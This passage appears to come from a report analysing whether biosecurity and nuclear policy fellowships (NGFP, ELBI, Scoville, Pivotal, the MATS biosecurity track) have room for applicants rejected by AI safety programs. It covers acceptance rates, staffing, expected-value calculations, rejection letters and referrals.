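**Present employer.** NSWG excludes federal employees and contractors, which would affect few AI safety applicants. Two other programs are open only to people with certain employers. PONI's Congressional Fellowship is for current congressional staff, and its first class has 18 members, four of them present or former NSWG fellows. CSIS's *Labs Nuclear Scholars Initiative* describes a week of training for employees of NNSA and the national laboratories. Both programs train people who already work in government or the national laboratories, so their places are not room for newcomers.

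Eligibility varies widely among applicants. A software engineer in India with a master's degree in computer science can apply to ELBI, and for one of the few Nuclear Scholars places for non-US citizens if she can get to Washington every month. She isn't eligible for any of the 96 full-time places, because Scoville excludes foreigners who live abroad and she has neither a doctorate nor a law degree. An American in the second year of a doctorate in machine learning is formally eligible for 77 of the 96, with 72 at NGFP and five at Scoville.

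### Whether any places are open

Every program that publishes its applicant numbers rejects most applicants. ELBI turned down at least 245 people for its 2026 class, and the NGFP at least 578 for 2025–26. Scoville turned down 205 of 208 in 2015. The AI-nuclear accelerator had 26 places for more than 100 applicants. Unless these programs grow, a rejected AI safety applicant who gets into one therefore takes a place that would have gone to someone else.

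A rejected AI safety applicant who gets a place in one of these programs may displace someone just as good. For 2024–25, NNSA and its partner agencies interviewed 133 candidates whom they didn't select, more than twice the number of near-misses in a round of MATS. Those candidates had met the citizenship rule and applied specifically to work on nuclear security. If NNSA had money for 60 more fellows, it wouldn't need AI safety applicants to fill the places.

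The higher acceptance rates at ELBI and the NGFP might seem to show that they have room. They mainly show that fewer people apply. If all 2,077 people without a MATS offer had applied to ELBI for 2026, its acceptance rate would have fallen from about 9 percent to 1 percent:

25 ÷ (270 + 2,077) = 1.1%

If only half of them were US citizens and those 1,039 or so had applied to the NGFP, its rate would have fallen from 11 percent to a little over 4:

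72 ÷ (650 + 1,039) = 4.3%

That is lower than the 5.7 percent at MATS. The programs would also have had to read thousands more applications to fill the same number of places.

There are only a few signs of spare capacity. RAND offers up to two Stanton fellowships a year and has one fellow for 2026–27, but an AI safety applicant is unlikely to qualify for the other place. NSWG extended its deadline for the 2026 class to December 19, so it may have had too few good applicants or wanted more to choose from. Its classes were larger from 2018 to 2020, which shows that congressional offices have hosted more fellows than they do now.

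Scoville also has more host organizations than it needs. According to its advice to finalists, an organization that hosts a fellow must wait two terms before hosting another. If 25 organizations each hosted one fellow every third term, Scoville could place about eight people a term, compared with two to four in recent classes. Some hosts might not want a fellow that often, but Scoville's money for salaries is what limits the class size.

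If all 32 near-misses from a single round of MATS who are likely to be US citizens applied to the NGFP, roughly three or four would get in at its usual rate of about 11 percent, or seven if they did twice as well as its other applicants. Both figures are too high, because some of the 32 won't be in graduate school or recently out of it, and others won't want to work on nuclear weapons. If all 63 near-misses applied to ELBI, about six would get in at its usual rate, and they would still need jobs. Scoville, NSWG and Stanton together might add one or two full-time places.

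On these assumptions, the existing programs could give full-time places to fewer than ten of the 2,077 people without an offer. They would displace other applicants, so the number of people entering nuclear policy wouldn't change. If the programs choose well, the field would gain only because each newcomer is somewhat better than the person displaced.

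## What it takes to add places in biosecurity and nuclear policy

Biosecurity and nuclear policy can take in more people overall only by adding fellowship places. Each new place needs a supervisor, somewhere for the fellow to work, funding, sometimes a security clearance, and an employer who will hire them afterwards. Programs that have recently grown, shrunk or changed subject show which of these are much harder to get than the others.

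### Mentors and host offices

MATS could nearly quadruple its classes in four years because AI companies, nonprofits and a government institute employ plenty of people who can supervise AI research. Biosecurity has far fewer potential supervisors. To explain why it started a biodefense fellowship, Pivotal cites Chris Bakerlee's estimate that around 160 people work full-time on biological threats to humanity's survival. Perhaps fewer than 30 work on the fellowship's subject, defense-in-depth, which means protecting people after prevention has failed.

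Pivotal's first biodefense class had 17 mentors, who probably made up a large part of the subfield, although some came from universities, think tanks or a therapeutics company and Bakerlee may not have counted them all. Pivotal isn't sure there will be enough mentors for large classes in future, and thinks their time may stay scarce until the field has more senior researchers.

The new programs also draw on the same people. Staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, mentor for both Pivotal and MATS. One of them offers several projects on MATS's *Evan Fields* page and warns applicants that one of the projects will probably be under way in a parallel fellowship when MATS starts.

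Mentoring takes few hours, however. If each of 20 Pivotal fellows gets an hour a week for nine weeks, the mentors give 180 hours in all, or about 11 each. Mentors can also give less time or delegate. MATS's *Sentinel Bio* describes one who offers half an hour a week, and the head of a disease-modeling group in the MATS biosecurity track has a postdoc or doctoral student check in with the fellow about weekly. The hours alone wouldn't prevent a second biodefense class. Good projects are probably scarcer, because someone has to know the subfield well enough to identify questions worth nine weeks of a newcomer's time.

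Placement fellowships need host offices, and NNSA, the main host of the largest program, has been losing staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NNSA's federal workforce fell from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* (2026). The NGFP grew from 65 fellows to 72 over that period, but the larger class started in June 2025 and may not show the full effect of the staff losses. Short-staffed offices might want more fellows, since fellows do junior employees' work while PNNL employs them, but these offices also have fewer experienced people to train them.

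### Money and clearances

Lack of money is the easiest limit to remove. When the Defense Department stopped funding ELBI, one new grant kept its classes about the same size. Pivotal paid its biodefense fellows £6,000 to £8,000 each, so stipends for a class of 20 come to between £120,000 and £160,000, before travel, meals and help with accommodation. One donor could double that budget with a single grant. Scoville has more hosts than fellows and mainly needs money for salaries.

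Security clearances slow growth, and more money can't fix that. Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA under President Biden, told Fortune (2025) that the agency's posts typically require high-level clearances and training that can take 18 months or longer. An NNSA Graduate Fellowship lasts 12 months, so if Congress funded 50 more places now, the new fellows would start the following June at the earliest, and some could spend much of their year waiting for clearance.

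### The programs added in 2026

None of the four programs below puts new people into cleared government posts. Their announcements don't include applicant numbers, and the programs are all too recent for anyone to say where their fellows went next.

**The MATS biosecurity track** is part of the autumn 2026 class, which runs until December 4. MATS started the track because it thinks AI tools are giving people new biological capabilities faster than safeguards can cope, and it wants work that could change outcomes within 6 to 12 months. Fellows can work on protective equipment, early detection, testing AI models for dangerous scientific abilities, or improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. One stream expects to have chat logs and lab notebooks from a 2026 study of how much AI helps novices.

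Almost anyone aged 18 or over can apply, and applicants don't need a biology degree. MATS tells people who doubt that their background fits to apply anyway and explain how they think about the threat, because "reasoning is more informative to us than credentials are." Individual mentors ask for more. One wants computational experience or an interest in statistical modeling. MATS already had a stream on biological misuse of AI before it created the track. For projects that test AI models, the mentors in MATS's *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe* stream want both engineering skill with language models and knowledge of biosecurity.

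MATS describes about eight streams in the track but doesn't say how many people each will take. One or two fellows per stream would make 8 to 16 places. An applicant MATS has rejected who has strong machine-learning skills would be a plausible candidate for the projects on AI models, but she would have to apply to MATS again. MATS says the track will continue in the January 2027 class.

**Pivotal's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship** is the most open of the four. Anyone aged 18 or over could apply, and Pivotal invited strong undergraduates, doctoral students, experienced engineers, founders and policy researchers. It wanted organizers as well as researchers because much of the work in biodefense isn't research. Pivotal had offered biosecurity places before on a smaller scale. Its summer fellowship covered pandemic preparedness alongside AI safety and governance when the Swiss Existential Risk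 Initiative renamed itself Pivotal Research in 2024 (Pivotal 2024).

Pivotal's reasons for adding the places would appeal to many AI safety applicants. It argues that AI helps novices more than experts, so more people may become able to attempt an attack, and that an attacker needs to get past the safeguards on AI models and DNA suppliers only once. Physical defenses don't depend on predicting the pathogen, because pathogens can enter the body in only a few ways. Pivotal calls biodefense a hedge for futures in which AI is a major source of biological risk, and it expects the dangerous period within the next 3 to 15 years. It concedes that AI may help defenders before it helps attackers, which would make the work less urgent than it claims.

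PONI's Congressional Fellowship takes staff from House and Senate personal offices and committees, and doesn't require nuclear experience. CSIS covers meals, travel and lodging, but fellows live on their congressional salaries. Someone MATS rejected would need a job in Congress before applying.

**Brown University's Pandemic Center** planned to choose at least five African professionals for a year-long fellowship starting September 1, 2026, according to its *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction Capabilities Across Africa Fellowship Announcement*. Each fellow works up to half-time on a project with a host such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, or the small office that supports the treaty banning biological weapons, and gets a $30,000 stipend. Applicants need a graduate degree, at least five years' experience in a field related to health security, and an employer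 willing to release them.

Carnegie, which is ending its support for Scoville, is paying $900,000 for Brown's three-year project. If Brown chooses five fellows every year, stipends will use half of the money. The project extends a program that began in 2024 with eight fellows, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Biosecurity Game Changers Fellowship*, so the program may not have grown much. Applicants without years of work in health security couldn't get in.

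| Program | Places | Who can apply | Open to a rejected AI safety applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS biosecurity track | Perhaps 8 to 16 | Anyone 18 or over | Yes, especially with coding or modeling skills |
| Pivotal Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | At least 20 | Anyone 18 or over | Yes |
| PONI Congressional Fellowship | 18 | Current congressional staff | Only if she already works in Congress |
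| Brown fellowship for African professionals | At least 5 | Professionals in Africa with five years in health security or a related field | Hardly ever |

The two open programs, both run by AI safety organizations, have roughly 28 to 36 places between them. None of the four programs added nuclear policy places for outsiders.

### Why ERA dropped biosecurity and nuclear risk

The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, by contrast, dropped biosecurity and nuclear risk for summer 2024 and accepted only projects on AI safety and governance. It had run every summer since 2021 and, according to ERA, had supported over 60 early-career researchers on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and other subjects by early 2024. ERA, formerly the Existential Risks Alliance, called the 2024 program the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship.

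ERA at first explained the change in a footnote, saying it wanted to direct its resources toward "an increasingly capable emerging technology." A former ERA research manager for AI governance pointed out that AI had already fit that description in 2023, and asked why ERA was dropping the other risks now. ERA replied that it had a comparative advantage in AI. It said it could easily find mentors and research managers because Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers, ERA was working with two AI research centers there, and its office also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub.

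ERA gave more weight to its alumni's careers. Four of the six alumni it featured had gone on to AI safety projects. ERA said this meant little about fellows in other fields but suggested that people early in their careers could make a significant impact at AI organizations, which seemed harder in "well-established fields like nuclear or climate change." It also cited the importance of AI safety and the chance to influence the technology while it was still developing, but said it didn't consider the other risks less important.

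Two former research managers at ERA disputed this account. The one for AI governance answered that the AI fellows had been more senior on average, that there had been many more of them, and that more jobs had opened in AI than in nuclear policy or climate over the previous year. The manager would therefore have expected them to do better whatever the value of the fellowship. Four stories out of six are also weak evidence, because a random choice of six would typically include four about AI if two-thirds of all fellows had worked on it.

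The other critic, who had managed research on climate change, objected to the sample. ERA had supported only seven climate fellows. Five had taken part the previous summer, and only three of those had been available for work for more than three months. Many fellows had also valued being with people from other fields. In one of the non-AI groups from 2022, 75 percent of the fellows now had jobs or doctoral offers in projects on AI risk. The groups were small, but that suggests people were leaving the other fields for AI, whereas absorbing AI safety applicants would require people to move the other way. MATS now encourages people from biosecurity and nuclear policy to apply to its own fellowship.

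The climate manager nevertheless agreed with ERA that there were more openings for talented junior people in AI safety than in comparable work on some of the other risks, and thought that on balance this seemed to support the switch. This is better evidence than ERA's six stories, because the manager was arguing against ERA's other reasons. But some AI fellows would have found those jobs without ERA, as a few applicants it rejected apparently did, so a fellowship in a field with fewer jobs might change more careers.

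These comments are from 2024, and the AI job market may have weakened since. MATS says 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. It previously gave a figure of 80 percent for pre-2025 alumni, but the newest alumni have had less time to find work.

ERA later returned to biosecurity, but only where it overlaps with AI. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week, full-time program with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, open to anyone aged 18 or over. A summer 2026 round followed. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* says the internship best suits, among others, people moving from adjacent fields, so a rejected AI safety applicant could apply. The main ERA fellowship for January to March 2027 still has only AI tracks. A partner with its own biosecurity contacts helped ERA bring that subject back, but nothing similar has happened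 for nuclear risk.

### The case that nuclear jobs go unfilled

The fourth premise behind the absorption idea is that fellows find jobs afterward. In nuclear policy, the best place to test this is NNSA, because it is a large employer and auditors have counted its staff repeatedly.

A 2020 study estimated that NNSA needed 684 more federal employees by fiscal 2026, a 41 percent increase, according to Government Executive (2024). That implies a target of about 2,350, so with 1,755 employees in early 2026 the agency was about 600 short. GAO (2024) found that NNSA's planned budget requests were about 200 positions below the full need. NNSA had a record year for hiring in 2024, but an internal study still put the shortfall at around 700, according to USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*.

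GAO found that NNSA's workload was at its highest since the Cold War, but the number of employees classed as mission-critical was still falling in October 2026 (Setty, 2026, *GAO Finds Workforce Slump In Nuclear Weapons Agency*). The White House requested $32.8 billion for NNSA in fiscal 2027, 12 percent more than the year before (Defense Daily, 2026, *White House Requests $32.8 billion For NNSA In Fiscal 2027 Topline*).

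Another Department of Energy office, which oversees nuclear cleanup, had an even higher vacancy rate. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) gives a rate of 45 percent at the end of fiscal 2025, up from 17 percent in GAO's 2024 report. Almost half the vacancies were in critical positions such as nuclear safety specialists, and many of the remaining staff will soon be eligible to retire.

Federal posts are also a small share of the jobs. NNSA oversees about 60,000 contractors, according to TRT World's *US nuclear agency furloughs staff as shutdown enters fourth week*, or 34 for each federal employee. Many former NNSA fellows go to contractors or national laboratories. About 70 percent of the 2024–25 fellows took jobs tied to national security, even though they finished in June 2025, after that year's first federal cuts.

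### The case that the jobs aren't there

A field can need more people without having jobs open for them. Arms Control Association's *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (2025) reports that NNSA fired about 300 people on February 13, 2025, and rehired almost all of them after protests from Congress, experts and the public. They were probationary employees, who generally have less than two years in government, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Mass terminations hit NNSA this week, all probationary employees fired* (2025). A fellow who moved into a federal job would also start on probation. USA Today reported that the episode left current and prospective staff unsure of the job stability that had made up for lower government pay. That October, during the government shutdown, NNSA put about 1,400 employees on unpaid leave.

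Vacant positions may not create many openings for newcomers. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed* (Cary, 2026) reports that the federal cleanup staff at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025, leaving 175 positions, or 46 percent, vacant. A federal hiring freeze limited how many the Department of Energy could refill, and its goal for the next year was to add 22 people, enough to fill about one vacancy in eight. The posts also don't suit most newcomers. Someone at Hanford can still be considered a new hire after two to five years, and a project director may need up to ten years to qualify fully.

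NNSA may not plan to return to its old size. In March 2026 its chief information officer, James Wolff, said AI would probably let the agency reduce the number of people supporting its mission and that he would "absolutely do that," according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce*. This is one official's expectation, and he runs information technology, not weapons or nonproliferation programs.

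NNSA has more work than its staff can do, but the government has been hiring too few people to close the gap. A contractor or national laboratory is therefore a better prospect than NNSA itself for someone finishing a fellowship. The openings also favor engineers and safety specialists. Before the cuts, one office close to nuclear policy, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, told auditors that it had trouble keeping scientific and technical staff because they were overworked. A technically trained US citizen might find a job there if hiring resumes, but there is little evidence about openings for policy generalists.

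### Biosecurity offices and nonprofits

The evidence on US government biosecurity jobs is more indirect. The Defense Department, which used to fund ELBI, cut its civilian workforce by more than 78,000 people, about 10 percent, in 2025. It also hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years because of a hiring freeze, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. These figures cover the whole department, so they don't show how many biosecurity posts it lost, but 2025 was a poor year to look for a first job there.

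Nonprofits are the other main employers of people who finish a policy fellowship. Scoville Peace Fellowship fellows have worked at 41 organizations since 1987, and the program says many of them have closed or shut their Washington offices. Scoville now has 27 partners, 25 of which have hosted a fellow, so about 16 former hosts are no longer partners. Hosts often hire their fellows, so these closures matter more to job seekers than to the program. The losses are spread over nearly forty years, and new partners have joined, but nuclear nonprofits have also lost their largest foundation funder in that time.

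Biodefense has the opposite problem, with new money and interest but few established employers. Pivotal describes the shortage of people as so large that one class of fellows could matter a great deal, but the shortage doesn't guarantee those fellows salaries. One MATS stream on physical defenses looks for fellows who might start an organization or contribute to an existing one, and Pivotal invited founders to apply, which suggests that some fellows will have to create their own jobs. If ten of Pivotal's 20 fellows wanted to stay in defense-in-depth, a subfield of 30 people would have to grow by a third in a year, and someone would have to fund the ten new jobs.

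## What a rejected applicant and the rejecting program can do next

Existing biosecurity and nuclear programs have room for few of the people AI safety programs reject, but any one applicant may get a place. Whether she should apply depends on how close she came to getting into the AI safety program, whether she needs an income, which programs she is eligible for, when they take applications, and whether applying is worth the time.

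### How close the applicant came

At MATS, the stage an applicant reached is the best clue to what a rejection means. Everyone on the waitlist had at least one stream that wanted them, while most people rejected before the third stage had been judged only by an LLM. Applicants to programs that don't disclose the stage can ask. In 2023 ERA gave feedback to about 20 rejected applicants who requested it, according to its *Hiring Retrospective*.

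One rejection is weak evidence about ability. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes an applicant who was rejected by Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and eight of the nine MATS streams listed, then accepted by the ninth. Most of the applicant's research had been in automated planning and mathematics. People who eventually succeed are more likely to write about it, though.

Rejected applicants can fix some faults in weeks rather than years. Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first class. According to Jacob, in *Lateral Workshop Applications*, the organizers interviewed nearly everyone who explained the field's priorities clearly, and most of the people they rejected hadn't absorbed those priorities. Applications written by an LLM consistently did worse. According to *MATS fellow selection*, MATS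 reviewers also seem to have marked down text that a detector flagged as AI-written. For ELBI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security removes applicants who use AI to write most of the essay or personal statement.

The next consideration is income. An applicant without a job needs a placement or research-training fellowship, but citizenship and degree rules exclude many people from most full-time nuclear places.

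### When the application windows fall

The programs have different application calendars, so someone rejected in early October 2026 had missed the ELBI deadline by a few days. In the table, "if the dates repeat" marks a date guessed from the previous round.

| Program | Latest published dates | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ELBI | August 15 to September 30, 2026 | Closed, probably until August 2027 |
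| Nuclear Scholars | Opens in fall 2026, for February 2027 | Open now or soon |
| NGFP | Opened August 1, 2026, for June 2027 | Check PNNL's closing date at once |
| Scoville, spring term | September 15 to October 20, 2025 | About two weeks left, if the dates repeat |
| Scoville, fall term | By January 9, 2026 | Three months left, if the dates repeat |
| NSWG | By December 19, 2025, after an extension | Probably open later in the year |
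| Stanton, at RAND | By December 14, 2026, for 2027–28 | Open |
| MATS | By June 7, for September 28, 2026 | The January 2027 class has probably closed |
| Pivotal | By May 3, for June 29, 2026 | An earlier round closed on November 30 |

The Stanton date comes from RAND's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program Application*. The MATS entry is an inference from the 16 weeks MATS left between the autumn deadline and the first day. The same gap before January 19 would put the deadline at the end of September. Scoville interviews candidates about 12 weeks after its deadline, so an applicant for the spring term may not get an answer until January.

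### Whether an application is worth the hours

Many people don't apply because the published odds are so low. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* treats an application as a bet and offers a calculator for it:

expected value = P × (financial value + intangible value − counterfactual value) + information value − cost of applying

P is the applicant's own chance of getting in. The financial value is Pivotal's stipend of £6,000 or £8,000 plus about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals. The intangible value covers contacts, career benefits and the good the applicant expects to do. The counterfactual value is what she would earn otherwise. The information value is what she learns by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. The cost is the hours spent multiplied by what an hour is worth to her.

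One of Pivotal's examples is an undergraduate who thinks he has a 2 percent chance of getting in and expects to spend four hours applying. He values his time at £20 an hour, would otherwise earn £3,000, and puts the fellowship's intangible value at £8,000.

0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) + £10 − £80 = +£180

The student should apply, and would break even at a chance of only about 0.6 percent. Pivotal's other example is a professional who has a 10 percent chance but would give up £16,000 of salary. If she puts the intangible value at £10,000 and spends three hours applying, at £60 an hour, the expected value of applying is −£20. She would need a chance of about 11 percent to break even. Her chance is five times the student's, but the fellowship is worth only £1,600 more to her than her job.

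The professional's result becomes +£40 if the application takes two hours, the most ERA asked people to spend on its form in 2023. Seventeen of the people ERA accepted reported spending an average of 6.8 hours, ranging from 1 to 20. At 6.8 hours, the professional's result falls to −£248, while the student's is still +£124. These fellows may have worked harder on the form than the people ERA rejected.

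A reader put off by low acceptance rates objected to several of Pivotal's assumptions in the comments. The reader argued that many applicants already send as many applications as they can, so an hour spent on one fellowship takes time from another application rather than from leisure. The reader added that an applicant's current job has intangible value, and that rejections are discouraging and mostly come without feedback, so applicants usually learn more from applying where their odds are better. The post's author accepted the point about the current job and thought that putting a higher price on the applicant's time could account for most of the other objections. For example, someone who hates applying might price an hour at £200.

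MATS's data support the reader's suspicion that a few applicants have a very good chance and most have almost none, since its streams ranked a far larger share of high scorers than of low scorers. An applicant's own chance is therefore probably above or below the published average. Applying could still be worthwhile for the student with a chance well below average, but not for the professional.

The intangible value should also be reduced by what someone else would have contributed in the same place. Pivotal suggests that someone who considers AI safety the most pressing problem might value contributing to it at tens of thousands of pounds. But if she hadn't applied, Pivotal would have given the place to another applicant, and the difference between their contributions may be small.

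### A US citizen with a master's in security studies

One hypothetical applicant is an American who finished her degree in May 2026 and applied to MATS's policy and strategy track but was not placed in a stream. She earns $1,500 a month from part-time work and wants a full-time job.

The NGFP is her best chance, with an acceptance rate of up to 11 percent on the latest figures. She is within 18 months of graduate school, and her subject fits. She is unlikely to win a Scoville Fellowship, which accepted 1.4 percent of applicants in 2015. Scoville counts graduate study in a relevant subject as a plus but prefers people without much public-interest or government experience in Washington, so an internship there could count against her. It also does not accept references from staff at its participating organizations, so a supervisor at CSIS, for example, could not write one for her.

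Suppose a Scoville application takes a rejected applicant 15 hours, her time is worth $25 an hour, and she values the fellowship's contacts and experience at $10,000. The fellowship pays $25,698 in salary over six months, and she would give up $9,000 to take it.

0.014 × ($25,698 + $10,000 − $9,000) − (15 × $25) = −$1

That is almost exactly break-even, before counting anything she learns. But applying again in the next round might take only five hours, because she could reuse the transcripts, references and personal essay. That second application would then be worth about $250, so the first attempt is worthwhile if she is willing to try twice.

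NSWG would probably want a stronger record than she has now, and the Stanton fellowships require a doctorate. She could apply to the Nuclear Scholars Initiative this fall and to ELBI next August, as long as she has a job to support herself. CSIS publishes no applicant numbers for the Nuclear Scholars Initiative, and ELBI accepts at most 9 percent of applicants.

At the published rates, one application to the NGFP, two to Scoville and another to MATS's policy track (3.8 percent) would give her about a 17 percent chance of at least one full-time offer:

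1 − (0.89 × 0.986 × 0.986 × 0.962) = 16.8%

This estimate assumes that she is an average applicant and that the four decisions are independent. Without the NGFP it is 6 to 7 percent, so she should check PNNL's deadline first.

### A machine-learning engineer who is not a US citizen

Suppose an engineer in Brazil with a master's in computer science reached the third stage at MATS, but no stream ranked him. Of the older biosecurity and nuclear programs, he could apply only to ELBI and, if CSIS again offers places to non-US citizens, to the Nuclear Scholars Initiative.

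Most of his options are in AI safety.

| Program | Published odds | What he should know |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, empirical track | 6.4% | Takes all nationalities |
| MATS, biosecurity track | None | Some projects need machine-learning skills more than biology |
| Pivotal Research Fellowship | About 3% | In person in London |
| Pivotal Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | None | At least 20 places planned for the first class |
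| ERA | About 1% | In person in Cambridge, England |
| Anthropic Fellows | None | Rolling applications, with stipends for the US, UK and Canada |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | None | Allows remote work; closed on May 3 |
| CBAI | None | Up to 15 places; requires a US work permit |
| SPAR | About 18% | Unpaid, part-time and remote |

The ERA and SPAR figures come from yeedrag, and a commenter on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* also put ERA at more than 3,000 applications for 30 places. According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, Anthropic's four-month program pays $3,850 a week in the US. He would need to ask whether Anthropic can help with a visa. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a program that requires no particular degree, so he should watch for a second round. The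 Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) would be an option only if he moved to the US with the right to work.

He has about a 10 percent chance of an offer, at the published acceptance rates, if he applies once each to MATS's empirical track, Pivotal and ERA. If biosecurity interests him, SPAR is the easiest way to test that interest, because it has biosecurity projects he could do while keeping his job and staying in Brazil. A finished project would also strengthen an application to Pivotal's biodefense fellowship or the MATS biosecurity track.

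### What programs write to the people they reject

In August 2026 the organizer of a new introductory AI safety fellowship in Lisbon published an analysis of rejection letters from 26 organizations. The organizer and colleagues had received or requested the letters, which weren't a random sample. The organizer used Claude to find their common features.

Almost all the letters invite the person to reapply. Nearly half recommend BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, and many mention the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. Both are of little use to someone who has already taken the courses. Another common suggestion is to publish some work. A few letters are only a few sentences long and contain almost no advice. None of the roughly 20 organizations the analysis lists as recommended works mainly on biosecurity or nuclear policy, so AI safety programs don't seem to be sending people to those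 fields.

The best rejection letters are tailored to the applicant. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. MATS writes differently to people rejected at different stages, and one person who reached the third stage got long comments on their work test, many of them LLM-generated. Horizon, which places people in US policy jobs, invites the strongest applicants rejected from its career accelerator to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts them on lists for employers.

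The organizer sorts rejected applicants into near-misses, people who need more training, long shots and people who chose the wrong track. People with visa, location or money problems have no category, although they are the ones a program in another country could help most.

In September the organizer published two rejection templates. In the one for near misses, the organizer tells the applicant she was among the strongest, explains what the selectors look for, suggests an event to join and asks her to apply again. In the one for long shots, the organizer suggests where to start learning and how to stay in touch, but also attributes the rejection to a lack of places and mentions strong applicants the program had to turn away. A long shot could easily take that to mean she had come close, and spend another year applying to the same programs. Adding a sentence that gives the stage she reached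 would prevent that.

Too many links can also send a rejection email to spam. This happened to some applicants ERA rejected in 2023, who thought ERA had never replied.

### Referring people to biosecurity and nuclear programs

A program could also refer an applicant it narrowly rejected directly to another program. The closest thing to a test of how many applicants would want this is ERA's 2023 fellowship, which offered AI, biosecurity, nuclear and climate projects in one application round. It received 631 applications from 556 people, so at most 75 people (13 percent) applied in more than one area, and some of them probably chose the two AI areas, governance and technical safety. Those two areas drew 294 applications, compared with 96 for biosecurity and 51 for nuclear risk. Some fellows ended up in an area that wasn't their first choice because only that one had accepted them. Before referring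 applicants, a program should therefore ask whether they would still want to work on biosecurity or nuclear policy if they could get an AI safety place.

The referral can be short, but it needs to tell the receiving program how far the applicant got, what reviewers thought was strong and weak, and why she didn't get a place. A writing sample would be more useful to Scoville or NSWG than any score for machine-learning research. The applicant should supply her citizenship and degree dates herself, and only if the receiving program has rules about them.

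Programs that ask rejected applicants for consent to share their data should name the recipients. An applicant who agrees to share her data with "other organizations" probably has AI safety groups in mind and may not want her file sent to the contractor that runs a nuclear weapons agency's fellowship. Programs that hold data on European applicants would also need legal advice before sharing it. Some AI safety groups already accept referrals. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) links to a form for recommending possible fellows, but anyone who fills it in should ask the person first.

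Most referrals would only add people to another program's applicant pool. If all 63 MATS near-misses applied to ELBI, at ten hours each, they would spend 630 hours and win about six places that would otherwise go to other applicants. A referral is worth more if the receiving program has agreed to let a few people, perhaps five a year, go straight to an interview. The organizer in Lisbon doubts that programs trust each other enough for that. ELBI also can't use a referral made in October until the following August.

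Referring a rejected applicant works better when the receiving program is short of suitable people rather than places. Pivotal, for example, was recruiting research managers for its biodefense work in 2026, a role that might suit an applicant too senior for a fellowship.

Someone has to record what happens after referrals to find out whether they help. ERA forwarded some of its 2023 applicants to MATS and other programs and thought this "may have been quite valuable," but it reported no outcomes. A useful record would include whether each person applied, got an interview and got an offer, and what they were doing a year later. The receiving program should also report whether the person filled a place that would otherwise have stayed empty. MATS could also refer a random half of its near-misses and compare their outcomes with those of the other half. If about 10 percent of all the near-misses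 found places in the new field, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points for one class and 7 for four classes combined, so only a large effect would show up quickly.

### The case for reapplying in AI safety

Telling people to reapply is simpler and, for near-misses, probably better advice. Streams at MATS ranked returning applicants more than twice as often as first-timers in summer 2026. If two-thirds of the ranked applicants in each group got offers, as in the class as a whole, about 10 percent of returning applicants got in, compared with about 4 percent of first-timers. The rate for returning applicants is about the same as the rate at ELBI or the NGFP. MATS is also moving to three classes a year, while ELBI and the NGFP take one.

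Returning applicants to MATS seem to have gained at least as much of their advantage late in the process as in the early stages, although MATS attributes most of it to the early stages. They were 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the third stage with an empirical application, and those who reached it were 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. The two groups' average scores at that stage were nearly the same, 2.51 and 2.44, so mentors apparently saw something in returning applicants that the scores didn't measure.

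These figures don't show what would happen if every rejected applicant tried again, because MATS doesn't know how close the returning applicants had previously come to getting an offer. In its analysis, MATS recommends recording applicants' earlier results, which would help to answer this. The advice to reapply can also help only a limited number of people. If all 2,077 people without an offer reapplied alongside 1,633 new applicants, and the number of offers stayed at 126, the acceptance rate would be 3.4 percent.

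Reapplying makes most sense for someone like the engineer in Brazil, who reached the third stage and has time to improve his application. In MATS's analysis across several classes, a publication record was the most consistent signal, and a reference from someone at an AI safety organization helped more than any other kind. A few months on a SPAR project could give him both, and he would lose nothing if he later decided to work on biosecurity.
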